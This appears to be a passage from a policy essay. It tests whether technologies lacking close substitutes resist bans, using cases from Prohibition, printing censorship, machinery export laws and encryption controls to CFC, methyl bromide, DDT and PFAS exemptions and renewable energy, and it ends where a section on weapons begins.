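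From January 1920 to December 1933 the US Constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. The law exempted wine for religious services and spirits that doctors prescribed, and bootleggers supplied much of the remaining demand.

Nobody kept sales records for the illegal alcohol trade during Prohibition, so economists have had to infer how much people drank. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed over the next several years to between 60 and 70 per cent. Consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition, and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

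The partial recovery in drinking fits the idea that unmet demand wears a ban down. Becker and colleagues note that most legal brewers and distillers left the industry and were replaced by firms better at dodging or bribing the police. These firms probably took a few years to get organized. Even then, Americans were drinking about a third less than before Prohibition. The ban failed to eliminate alcohol, but it did quite well if stopping a technology means reducing its use.

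Other estimates of the reduction are smaller. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, cites Clark Warburton's finding that alcohol purchases may have fallen by 20 per cent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) used each state's death rate from liver disease and estimated that constitutional Prohibition reduced these deaths by 10 to 20 per cent. Earlier bans by individual states had hardly any effect, possibly because drinkers in a dry state could get alcohol from a neighbouring one. Liver disease mostly reflects heavy drinking, so it may understate how much moderate drinkers cut down.

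It is less clear that higher prices caused the fall. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price would have to rise to between 2 and 2.8 times its old level to reduce consumption to between 60 and 70 per cent of the old quantity. But Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, finds some evidence that prices may not have risen substantially, perhaps because illegal sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply. If so, the inconvenience of finding a supplier, the fear of bad liquor or respect for the law must have caused much of the fall. Becker and colleagues account for inconvenience by adding the user's trouble and risk to the money price. Respect for the law is harder to fit into their model, since it reduces demand itself.

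Drinkers who could not get safe alcohol sometimes got poisonous alcohol. In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka find that deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes accidental poisonings, fell by 11.6 per cent in cities that allowed alcohol again. They also link repeal to an even larger rise in infant deaths, and conclude that repeal's immediate effect on public health was probably negative. The ban therefore did harm through dangerous substitutes, but this was not necessarily its largest effect on health.

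It is also unclear whether demand from drinkers brought about the repeal of Prohibition. The historian Blocker (2006), in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, says that the usual view of Prohibition as a failure has a flimsy historical basis. *Alcohol as cultural asset* (2021), a review of the place of drinking in Western societies, attributes repeal to the Depression and not to organized crime. On this account, the decisive pressure came from the treasury, which needed money, had given up alcohol taxes in 1920 and could no longer easily replace them. Prohibition had already survived years of bootlegging. The need for revenue is still pressure in the sense of premise 3, but no one could have told from drinkers' spending when that pressure would become too great.

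### Printing and religious dissent

Barnett and colleagues give three older examples of governments that failed to hold back a technology: Catholic monarchies with the printing press, Britain with industrial machinery, and the United States with strong encryption. In all three cases, the government kept using the technology while trying to keep it from other people or restrict how they used it. The examples are therefore better evidence about whether governments can control a technology's spread and use than about whether a society can give it up.

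Catholic rulers used the press for laws, prayer books and their own propaganda, but they tried to suppress heretical writing, mainly by licensing printers and banning particular books. Protestants wanted to spread arguments and vernacular scripture quickly to many people. They could also preach, sing hymns and copy manuscripts, but no scribe could match a press for speed or cost, so printing had no close substitute for this purpose.

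In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters in Paris and other towns attacking the Mass, Francis I of France banned all printing on pain of death. He backed down within weeks. Licensing lasted far longer. The French crown kept it until the Revolution, and the Roman Church maintained its index of forbidden books from 1559 to 1966. French Protestants got around the controls by importing books from Geneva, where the authorities supported them.

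Barnett and colleagues judge the controls by whether they stopped Protestantism from growing, and conclude that the controls failed. Large Protestant movements did emerge in the German lands and France, but in Spain and Italy Protestantism never became more than a small minority faith. Censorship was only part of the reason, because inquisitors also arrested and sometimes executed the readers. Still, where one authority controlled the territory and was willing to use force, restrictions on an irreplaceable technology seem to have held for centuries. They delayed Protestantism's growth very little in much of Germany but almost permanently in Spain.

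### Britain's machinery laws

Britain's ban on exporting machinery began long before the early 19th century, the date Barnett and colleagues give. In *Damming the Flood*, a study of the Board of Trade's records, Jeremy (1977) lists textile laws from 1695 onwards. Parliament added more throughout the 18th century, including laws in the 1780s that covered equipment for metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and the machinery ban lasted until 1843. Jeremy finds that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity.

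Foreign manufacturers wanted to make cloth and other goods as cheaply as the British. They could smuggle British machines, hire people who knew how to build them, or buy from a maker outside Britain. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of Anglo-French rivalry in the 18th century, describes how France kept recruiting British workers and acquiring British machines despite a 1719 law. William Cockerill, a carpenter from Lancashire, began building spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799. His son John founded a large industrial works at Liège in 1817, according to the textbook *A History of Western Society*.

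On 10 August 1843, William Gladstone described the smuggling when he asked the House of Commons to repeal the ban. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he cited a customs official named Deane, who had testified in 1824 that people evaded the law in "numberless instances" and said the same 17 years later. Exporters took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If officers seized some, hardly anyone else wanted them, so the owner could buy them back for a nominal sum and export them after all. The law also listed old, clumsy machines but left out valuable new ones. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article, adds that smugglers could buy insurance against discovery. If so, the risk of confiscation had become part of the price, as in Becker and colleagues' formula.

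Gladstone's figures show how little the ban cost foreign manufacturers. He said that when they depended on smuggling, they paid 50 per cent more for machinery than their British competitors. After Belgians learned to make machines of equal quality, the difference fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. Opponents of repeal had themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods. Even the 50 per cent premium would then have added only about 2.5 per cent to the cost of the goods, which a manufacturer would pay without much hesitation.

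Officials also weakened the ban through exemptions. The Board of Trade could license exports case by case. According to Hansard, a speaker told the House of Lords on 21 August that Treasury orders already permitted the export of most machines on the prohibited list. Some merchants used a licence for one shipment to cover several, sending parts at different times so that officers could not easily tell whether the merchants had exceeded the licence.

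Gladstone had reason to make the law look useless because he was proposing its repeal, and the machine makers who supported him wanted foreign orders. But some of his evidence is hard to explain if the ban was working. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. Makers in Zurich reportedly stopped building cotton machines once Britain relaxed the ban, because they could not compete with Lancashire. This suggests that the ban had helped create the foreign industry that was defeating it by giving Britain's customers a substitute supplier.

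The length of the delay is harder to establish. Cockerill started work in Belgium thirty years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in England, but the ban does not account for all of those years. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2009) compares the profitability of the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning several threads at once, in Britain, France and India. It was profitable only in Britain, where wages were unusually high relative to the price of equipment. French and Indian manufacturers would have had little use for it even if Britain had exported it without restrictions.

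Competition from British cloth mattered too. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* looks at the wars of 1803 to 1815, when some parts of the French Empire became much better protected from British trade than others. The protected regions expanded mechanized spinning more, and they still had more of it in the long run. French manufacturers could evidently get or build the machines during a war with Britain, but many of them had lacked a market where the machines were profitable. The ban probably delayed mechanization by raising its cost a little, while wages and competition explain much of the rest of the delay.

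### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government had long controlled the export of strong encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s ordinary companies and computer users began to want it for email, online payments and phone calls. Weak encryption was legal to export, but it was a poor substitute. In 1995 a French student used his institute's computers to break a message protected with the 40-bit keys that American rules allowed in exported software, which took about eight days.

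Barnett and colleagues overstate some of this history when they say that the US government prosecuted developers, promoted mandatory backdoors through the Clipper chip and saw these efforts collapse within five years. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP spread abroad after 1991, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that gave the government a way to recover the keys, was officially voluntary. The government announced it in 1993 and had largely given it up by 1996. Limits on exporting encryption lasted longer, until officials lifted most of them in 2000. Americans could use strong encryption within the United States throughout this period.

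The government had other problems besides the lack of a close substitute. Programmers outside the United States could write their own encryption software from published mathematics, and anyone with a copy of PGP could make another for almost nothing. Zimmermann's supporters exported the program as a printed book, which volunteers abroad scanned back into a computer. The controls therefore barely made encryption harder or more expensive for a determined user to get, and they would probably have failed against such users even if demand had been quite elastic.

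The export rules delayed strong encryption for everyone else by several years. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and American companies shipped weaker versions abroad until near the end of the 1990s. In 2015, long after the rules were relaxed, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the old export-grade keys. A control can thus delay a technology's ordinary use even when it fails to keep the technology from those who most want it.

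### Size and urgency

An elasticity is a ratio of percentages, so it doesn't measure how many people want a product. If the price doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, spending rises by 41 per cent whether buyers were spending 10,000 a year or 10 billion, but the larger trade can finance a private army and the smaller one only a few smugglers. The pressure on a ban also depends on how soon people need the product. A patient who will die this month without a drug has more reason to break the law than one who can wait ten years for a cure.

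Human cloning has no substitute, because no other technology produces a child with nearly the same genes as one existing person. Barnett and colleagues attribute the absence of human cloning to how slowly any competitive advantage from it would arrive.

This explanation makes sense for governments, because a state that cloned its best scientists would have to raise the children first and could not be sure they would want to do science. But it doesn't explain the behaviour of would-be parents, who would have the child they wanted in nine months. If many people had badly wanted a cloned child, a busy illegal market should have developed long ago, whatever the effect on national power.

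Low demand is probably a better explanation for the restraint on human cloning. Most infertile couples want a baby, not a copy of someone, so for them cloning does have substitutes, including in vitro fertilization, donated eggs or sperm, and adoption. A small group might still want cloning, such as people who want a genetic child without any donor or parents who hope to replace a child who died. Cloning is also dangerous. The scientists who produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 got one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had got two live births from 79 cloned monkey embryos. Nobody has credibly shown that cloning can produce a healthy human baby, so Barnett and colleagues may also be too quick to call it feasible.

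There has been little pressure to use cloning, so it is weak evidence that people can resist an irreplaceable technology under pressure. It does show that a technology can be irreplaceable without creating such pressure. The lack of a substitute makes interested people harder to satisfy in another way, but it doesn't increase their number.

Heritable genome editing is a more revealing case because the potential demand is larger. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease already have an alternative. A clinic can create several embryos, test them and transfer one without the disease. This doesn't help in the rare cases where every embryo will be affected, such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis. These couples can use a donor, but then one of them will not be a genetic parent.

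In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had a simpler way to keep a father from infecting his children, washing his sperm before fertilization, so the editing gave the twins little extra benefit. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

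Many countries prohibit heritable gene editing, and the US Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop regulators from considering applications for clinical trials. In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year international moratorium. The same year, investors openly prepared for the restrictions to end, and American start-ups announced that they had raised money for research on editing embryos.

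So far this roughly fits the modest conclusion, because screening satisfies most of the medical demand. But screening can only choose among the embryos a couple has, so it cannot give a child a trait for which neither parent has the genes. If editing became safe and parents began to want it for intelligence or resistance to common diseases, screening would be a much poorer substitute, and a very large number of people could be interested in editing. Parents might also feel they had to decide before their next child was born, even though any competitive advantage to a country would be twenty years away.

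## Chemicals and medicines: exemptions and new alternatives

Lawmakers often ban a chemical but exempt uses that have no substitute. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is the best-known treaty of this kind. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which once cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light.

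### The essential-use test

In 1992 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 1996, and they needed a rule for uses that could not stop in time. UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, records the essential-use test they adopted. A use qualifies only if it passes both parts:

1. It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
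2. There is no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and also acceptable for health and the environment.

Even when a use passes the test, newly made CFCs are allowed only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce their use and emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are insufficient. Governments nominate uses, a panel of experts reviews the nominations, and the members decide together. The panel also considers which earlier exemptions no longer qualify, so a use can lose its exemption when an alternative becomes available.

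The second part roughly tests whether a close substitute exists. The first part is a separate requirement, and an irreplaceable product can fail it if society doesn't need the product.

CFCs also propelled the drug out of metered-dose inhalers, the small canisters that many people with asthma carry. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) put this use at some 10,000 tonnes a year, for around 500 million inhalers. Inhalers easily passed the first part of the test, and they kept passing the second for about twenty years because manufacturers had to reformulate each drug for a new propellant.

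The treaty's members allowed a temporary exemption because patients had too few CFC-free replacements in 1996. APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), a notice from a technology centre for Asia and the Pacific, says there were none, but UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* (2010) dates the first to 1994, when a company in Britain launched a salbutamol inhaler that used a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) instead. That inhaler could not meet the needs of hundreds of millions of patients on many different drugs.

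The FDA, the American medicines regulator, said US law did not permit CFC use to continue once acceptable alternatives existed, and proposed to judge this separately for each active ingredient. *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* lists an American HFC inhaler for albuterol (salbutamol) in 1996, yet companies could sell the CFC version until the end of 2008. Price and supply contributed to the delay. Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that the new inhalers were scarce and could cost up to three times as much, and that some manufacturers were reluctant to switch while cheaper ones remained on sale. The ban removed nearly all generic inhalers from the market, and *Trends in Inhaler Prescriptions and Associated Cost in the United States* links this to a steep rise in spending. An alternative can therefore be good enough to end an exemption and still leave patients worse off.

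The CFC ban held even though it left some Americans with mild asthma without a comparable nonprescription inhaler for nearly seven years. Primatene Mist, an epinephrine inhaler, had been sold without a prescription since 1956. *A Dose-Ranging Study of Epinephrine Hydrofluroalkane Metered-Dose Inhaler (Primatene® MIST)* reports that the CFC version left the market in December 2011 and that the FDA approved an HFC version only in November 2018. Other inhalers treated the same symptoms but required a prescription.

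By 2009 manufacturers needed only about 2,300 tonnes of CFCs a year for inhalers. Russia asked for 212 tonnes for 2014, and UNEP records that the expert committee recommended half. Russia then said it would make no further requests. UNEP's *Decision XXVI/2* gave China the only exemption for 2015, which was for 182.61 tonnes. APCTT says that the use of inhaled medicines doubled over the twenty years, so the phase-out did not make patients give up treatment.

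The test can't restrain a country that rejects its result. In the mid-1990s a Russian delegate told a UNEP meeting that his country would keep making halons, chemicals used in some fire extinguishers, because it had found no satisfactory solution for certain strategic uses. An expert at the same meeting said that halon users elsewhere already had alternatives for many uses, which left more of the existing stock for the rest. Olson made the same point about grain, which people can stop using for beer so that they still have enough for bread.

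### Methyl bromide in American fields

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill insects, worms, weeds and fungi. Members of the Montreal Protocol added it to their list of controlled substances in 1992 because it damages the ozone layer. They later agreed that developed countries would stop making and importing it by 2005, except for "critical" uses. Quarantine treatments have a separate exemption.

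The critical-use test resembles the essential-use test but is easier to pass. It requires that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and that no feasible alternative suits the particular crop and circumstances. A strawberry farmer can meet these conditions without showing that strawberries are critical for the functioning of society.

The United States was by far the largest user of the exemption. The table's figures for exemptions come from UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024). The figures for stocks, which companies had produced before 2005, come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*.

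| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes) | Old US stocks at year's end (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 4,271 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 3,064 |
| 2010 | 3,235 | 1,803 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 1,249 |
| 2012 | 994 | 627 |
| 2013 | 562 | 357 |
| 2014 | 442 | 158 |
| 2015 | 377 | – |
| 2016 | 235 | – |
| 2017 | 0 | – |

The first exemption was 37 per cent of what the country had used in 1991, a large amount for a substance that was supposed to have been phased out. PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, had warned that considering economic difficulties would allow use to continue, and in 2005 it seemed to be right. Congress also helped American growers. The United States had planned to end production in 2001, but a law passed in 1998 forbade the regulator to end it before 2005, according to the Federal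 Register (2015), the US government's journal of regulations.

The rule about stocks had little effect in the early years. American companies began 2005 with 12,994 tonnes in storage, more than the whole exemption, and still made or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses that year. UNEP's panel points out that private owners hold the stocks and may not make them readily available to the farmers who need them.

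Old stocks also make the trend hard to interpret, because a falling exemption could mean either that farmers had found alternatives or that they were using up stored gas. The panel warns against treating it as direct evidence that they had found alternatives. But stocks can explain only part of the decline, since they had almost run out by the end of 2014 and the exemption still fell to zero within three years. For 2016 the regulator turned down tomato growers in Michigan, almond growers in California and the country's golf course superintendents, among others, because it judged that they had feasible alternatives. It kept the exemptions for cured pork and some strawberry fields but refused Florida's strawberry growers.

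By 2024 only one nomination for an exemption remained among all the treaty's members, for 2.85 tonnes at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Growers elsewhere had switched successfully to other fumigants, but the island's government would not allow those because of concerns about groundwater. The nursery therefore lacked a substitute partly because of a second restriction.

Methyl bromide fits fairly well with the modest conclusion that technologies without a good substitute are harder to restrain. Growers pressed hard for exemptions where alternatives were poor, and the exemptions shrank as alternatives improved. The case is also better evidence than most weapons cases, because officials judged the alternatives for each crop in advance and published their reasons. The loose test for exemptions let growers in the United States keep using methyl bromide for twelve more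 years, but it may also have discouraged them from seeking the ban's repeal.

### DDT, morphine and PFAS

In 2001 governments agreed on the Stockholm Convention, which restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in animals. It covers the insecticide DDT, but Annex B lets countries make and use DDT to control insects that spread disease, above all the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Countries may do so only when they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative locally.

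South Africa's experience with malaria shows that a substitute that seems effective can stop working within a few years. In 1996 the country replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another group of insecticides, for spraying inside houses. A mosquito species that could survive pyrethroids then returned, and malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government went back to DDT that year and cases fell sharply, although doctors also began using a better drug at about the same time.

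The exemption for DDT has no end date. Members of the Stockholm Convention considered a deadline of 2020, according to *Beyond DDT*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer. India opposed the deadline, according to a headline in Down To Earth's *Conference of the Parties (CoP) to the Stockholm Convention*. The Belarusian environment ministry reported that the convention's expert group concluded in 2022 that countries relying on DDT might need to keep using it (Minpriroda, 2022). The group was still reporting to members on this in 2025. CFC inhalers needed fresh approval for a stated tonnage, whereas a country using DDT largely judges its own alternatives, which probably makes the DDT exemption easier to keep. But a wrong judgement about DDT also does more harm, because people may die of malaria.

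Morphine's position is even more secure. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 limits narcotics to medical and scientific purposes, and its preamble calls their medical use "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering". Doctors can use synthetic opioids such as fentanyl instead, but the convention controls most of those too. Its drafters did not expect anyone to give up strong painkillers, so they tried to separate patients from recreational users through prescriptions, trade permits and national estimates of need.

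Article 3 of the convention also includes a test for substitutes, with a stricter category for drugs that are especially liable to abuse and have no substantial therapeutic advantage over other drugs. Heroin is in this category, and most countries, though not Britain, no longer allow doctors to prescribe it, since morphine relieves the same pain. Heroin and morphine therefore have quite different legal positions despite their similar effects, partly because morphine can replace heroin.

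The shortage of morphine in poor countries does not fit the argument well. In 2017 a commission of *The Lancet*, a medical journal, reported that countries distributed about 298.5 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids a year, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. Poverty and a lack of trained doctors are partly responsible, but so are strict national rules and officials' fear of addiction. Millions of people in severe pain have gone without a drug that a treaty calls indispensable, yet the restrictions have survived. Under premise 2, their need should create pressure to loosen the rules, but need does this only when people can act on it. Dying patients can rarely organize, and most have no money to buy opioids illegally.

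The newest large application of the essential-use test is to PFAS, a family of more than 10,000 fluorinated chemicals that resist heat, water and grease and hardly break down in nature. *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out* (Cousins et al., 2019) draws on the Montreal test to classify a number of uses. It classes ski wax as non-essential, most firefighting foam as replaceable, and some medical devices as essential for now. Ski wax fails the first part of the test, so it would be non-essential even if no other wax were as fast. The International Ski Federation has since banned fluorinated wax from its races.

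The European Union has accepted the test as policy but has not made it the legal basis for restricting PFAS as a whole. The European Commission promised in 2020 to phase out PFAS except where they are essential for society, and in April 2024 it published criteria that closely follow the Montreal test. The criteria are guidance and are not binding unless a particular law adopts them. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway had already proposed a general restriction in January 2023 under the EU's existing chemicals law, which weighs risks against social and economic costs.

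Their proposal still depends heavily on whether substitutes exist. Most uses would end after 18 months. A use would get five more years if an alternative was being developed, and twelve if nobody had found one or if certifying it would take a long time. The five countries published a revised version in August 2025, which also considers letting some uses continue under emission controls. The European Chemicals Agency scheduled its committees' opinions for 2026, after which the Commission and the member states must decide. The EU has moved faster on firefighting foam, for which fluorine-free alternatives exist. It restricted PFAS in foam in October 2025, giving the most difficult sites up to ten years to switch.

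### Which came first, the treaty or the substitutes

An exemption gives users time until someone develops an alternative, and the ban itself may prompt that development. If so, the lack of a substitute when a ban begins is less of an obstacle than premises 2 and 3 suggest. CFCs are the best test of this because the dates are well documented.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. The main American use was in spray cans, which already had good substitutes. Butane and propane were cheaper propellants, though flammable, and many products worked with a pump or as a roll-on. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronics. Manufacturers had designed the equipment around CFCs, which don't burn and are barely toxic.

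DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It looked for replacements in the late 1970s and identified several candidates, including HFC-134a, which later became the standard coolant in cars. Around 1980 it stopped most of this work. The candidates would cost more to make, and without regulation no customer had a reason to buy them. In 1986 DuPont indicated that it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and that they would cost several times as much as CFCs. That September it publicly supported an international limit on CFCs.

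Governments signed the treaty in September 1987. It required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, to cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and to halve it from 1998. Developing countries had ten more years. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and to review the limits regularly with the help of expert panels.

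DuPont still acted like a company without a substitute for CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

Development then went quickly. Within months of the signing, chemical companies began jointly testing the toxicity of the new compounds. In January 1988 the telecommunications company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm presented a solvent made partly from citrus peel that could clean circuit boards. Electronics firms later found solder that left so little residue that many boards needed no cleaning, an example of functional substitution. The first commercial plants for HFC-134a opened around the end of 1990, and by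 the mid-1990s nearly all new cars used it. The treaty's members tightened the rules during this period, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000 and in 1992 to end it by 1996.

Many accounts credit substitutes for the success of the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont came to support regulation because it expected to profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin margins, and a company with a lead in research could earn more by selling expensive replacements. On this view, the treaty succeeded because the largest producer already had something else to sell, and Barnett and colleagues could treat CFCs as another case like nuclear energy.

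Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, disagrees. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), he argues that the treaty led industry to develop the substitutes. Before 1987, each firm had good reasons to hold back from developing them, since it might spend heavily on a product that nobody would be forced to buy. The treaty made it clear that the market for CFCs would shrink. Its expert panels also brought together engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who found many solutions that the producers had not thought of and told governments what was feasible. Governments could then set stricter limits, which encouraged further work.

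The timeline should decide between the two views. The companies knew of the main candidate substitutes in the 1970s, but they committed serious money to factories only after September 1987, and customers could not buy the product until about three years after the signing. CFCs therefore had no close substitute for cooling and several other uses when governments signed, because nobody could yet buy one at scale. The years from 1980 to 1986 also strongly support Parson's view, because DuPont had the chemistry but chose not to develop it while there was no prospect of regulation.

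But negotiators had reason to expect a substitute. DuPont had estimated that one would take about five years, and the first cut was not due until almost six years after they signed. Much of that cut could come from known methods, since spray cans still accounted for more than a quarter of world CFC use. Members agreed to a complete phase-out only in 1990, when the first factories for substitutes were nearly finished. In 1987 the treaty needed a credible expectation of a substitute, and it then gave companies a reason to produce one. The modest conclusion still holds, but the lack of a substitute looks much less permanent.

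### Illegal CFC-11

Some people can still prefer an old product after a substitute has taken over the market. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of CFC-11, which is banned, had risen since 2012, although they should have been falling. The increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily account for it, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again, about eight years after production was supposed to have ended everywhere.

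The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers in China that year. Eighteen companies told it that they used CFC-11 in insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. The most common replacement was also being phased out because it harms the ozone layer, though less than CFC-11 does, so it was likely to become more expensive and harder to get. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

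The Chinese government inspected factories and punished some producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase. At its height, the illegal trade added emissions equal to about 4 per cent of the annual world total in the late 1980s. Legal replacements had therefore removed the great majority of demand, but a fairly small price difference was enough to bring some back. Compliance recovered because the remaining users could switch once they faced inspections. Foam makers with no alternative would have had much more reason to hide or resist.

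### Fossil fuels and renewable energy

Ten years after the Montreal Protocol, governments tried a similar approach with greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Most of the remaining countries with targets met them, some by buying credits from others. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50 per cent higher in 2012 than in 1990.

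Fossil fuels had no close substitute when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997. They supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy, and solar panels were far too expensive to replace them. CFCs were a minor product by comparison, and even DuPont earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them. The substitutes argument would predict that Kyoto would be weaker than the ozone treaty, but the two treaties also differed in other ways. A few dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined and eventually bound developing countries, and Kyoto did neither. Comparing the treaties therefore does not show how much of Kyoto's weakness came from the lack of substitutes.

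HFCs allow a somewhat better comparison, because they came under both treaties. They don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto counted them with carbon dioxide towards a single target for each country, but their use kept growing. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down under the ozone treaty, which had its own timetable, expert panels and money for poorer countries. By then manufacturers had less harmful coolants for many uses. IGSD, an advocacy group, estimated in 2014 that such a phase-down could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. Governments thus accepted a schedule for greenhouse gases that industry could largely replace, although they could not agree to give up fossil fuels.

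If Drago is right about renewable energy, people can develop a substitute where none exists. He thinks a technology's harms encourage this, because the greater the harm, the bigger the market for something better.

According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's report on power costs in 2024, electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, about 90 per cent less than in 2010. New onshore wind cost 3.4 cents. The agency found that 91 per cent of the new renewable capacity it studied produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Subsidies in Japan and Germany had created demand for solar panels when they were still expensive, and as sales grew, manufacturers, later mostly in China, learned to make them cheaply.

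Renewables provided 32 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, not close to half, as Drago says. Their share rose to about 34 per cent in the first half of 2025, when they overtook coal for the first time. Drago may have been counting nuclear power too, which brings the 2024 figure to about 41 per cent. Electricity is also only about a fifth of the energy that people use directly. Solar power is now a close substitute for a coal plant on a sunny afternoon, but a much poorer one on a winter night without storage, and aircraft and steelworks still have few affordable alternatives to fossil fuels.

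His claim about harm and markets holds only when the people harmed are also the buyers. Someone who has a bad reaction to one drug will pay for another. But most of the damage from coal falls on people other than the power station's owner, including people not yet born, so it gives the owner no reason to buy solar panels. This is why solar power needed public money for so long.

Developing a substitute for coal has also taken much longer than it did for CFCs. Solar cells date from 1954, and serious public funding began in the 1970s. DuPont could replace one molecule with a similar one in much the same machines, whereas replacing coal also means rebuilding power grids. Cheap renewables have made it easier for governments to limit coal, and Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. But the world burned a record amount of coal that year, and a global ban is still a long way off.

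### Making substitutes on purpose

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg (2022) argue that, as a general policy, governments, funders and researchers should pay attention to the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. They name three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as a filter does for a chimney. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as a sea wall does against rising water. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk.

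Only a substitute, in this sense, reduces demand for the risky technology. A filter may increase demand, since people are more willing to live near a cleaner power station. Substitutes are therefore the most useful of the three for making a ban last, and they can help before any agreement on a ban. For example, a state that can simulate a nuclear explosion on a computer has less reason to insist on testing.

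The policy requires someone to recognize the danger early and to know roughly what a replacement would look like. Both conditions held for CFCs by the late 1970s. The policy also needs paying customers. The ozone treaty created them by limiting the supply of CFCs, and Germany and Japan created them for solar power with subsidies. DuPont's abandoned research shows that a promising substitute may achieve little without them. It also helps if the substitute arrives early, before it has to displace decades of investment in the existing technology.

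Even a successful substitute may need replacing later. UNEP's medical committee estimated that HFC inhalers have about a tenth of the climate impact of the CFC inhalers they replaced. But HFCs still warm the climate, and the two that inhalers use also fall within the proposed European restriction on PFAS. Manufacturers are now developing a third generation of propellants, and one manufacturer expects to convert its whole range by 2030, according to a submission by the European Union.

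## Weapons that states gave up, and whether they were useful

The evidence on whether a banned weapon had a substitute comes mostly from battles, trials and staff papers, because armies rarely publish comparisons of weapons and their alternatives. Chemical regulators, by contrast, can ask farmers and manufacturers what they would use instead.

### Bullets, fragments and lasers

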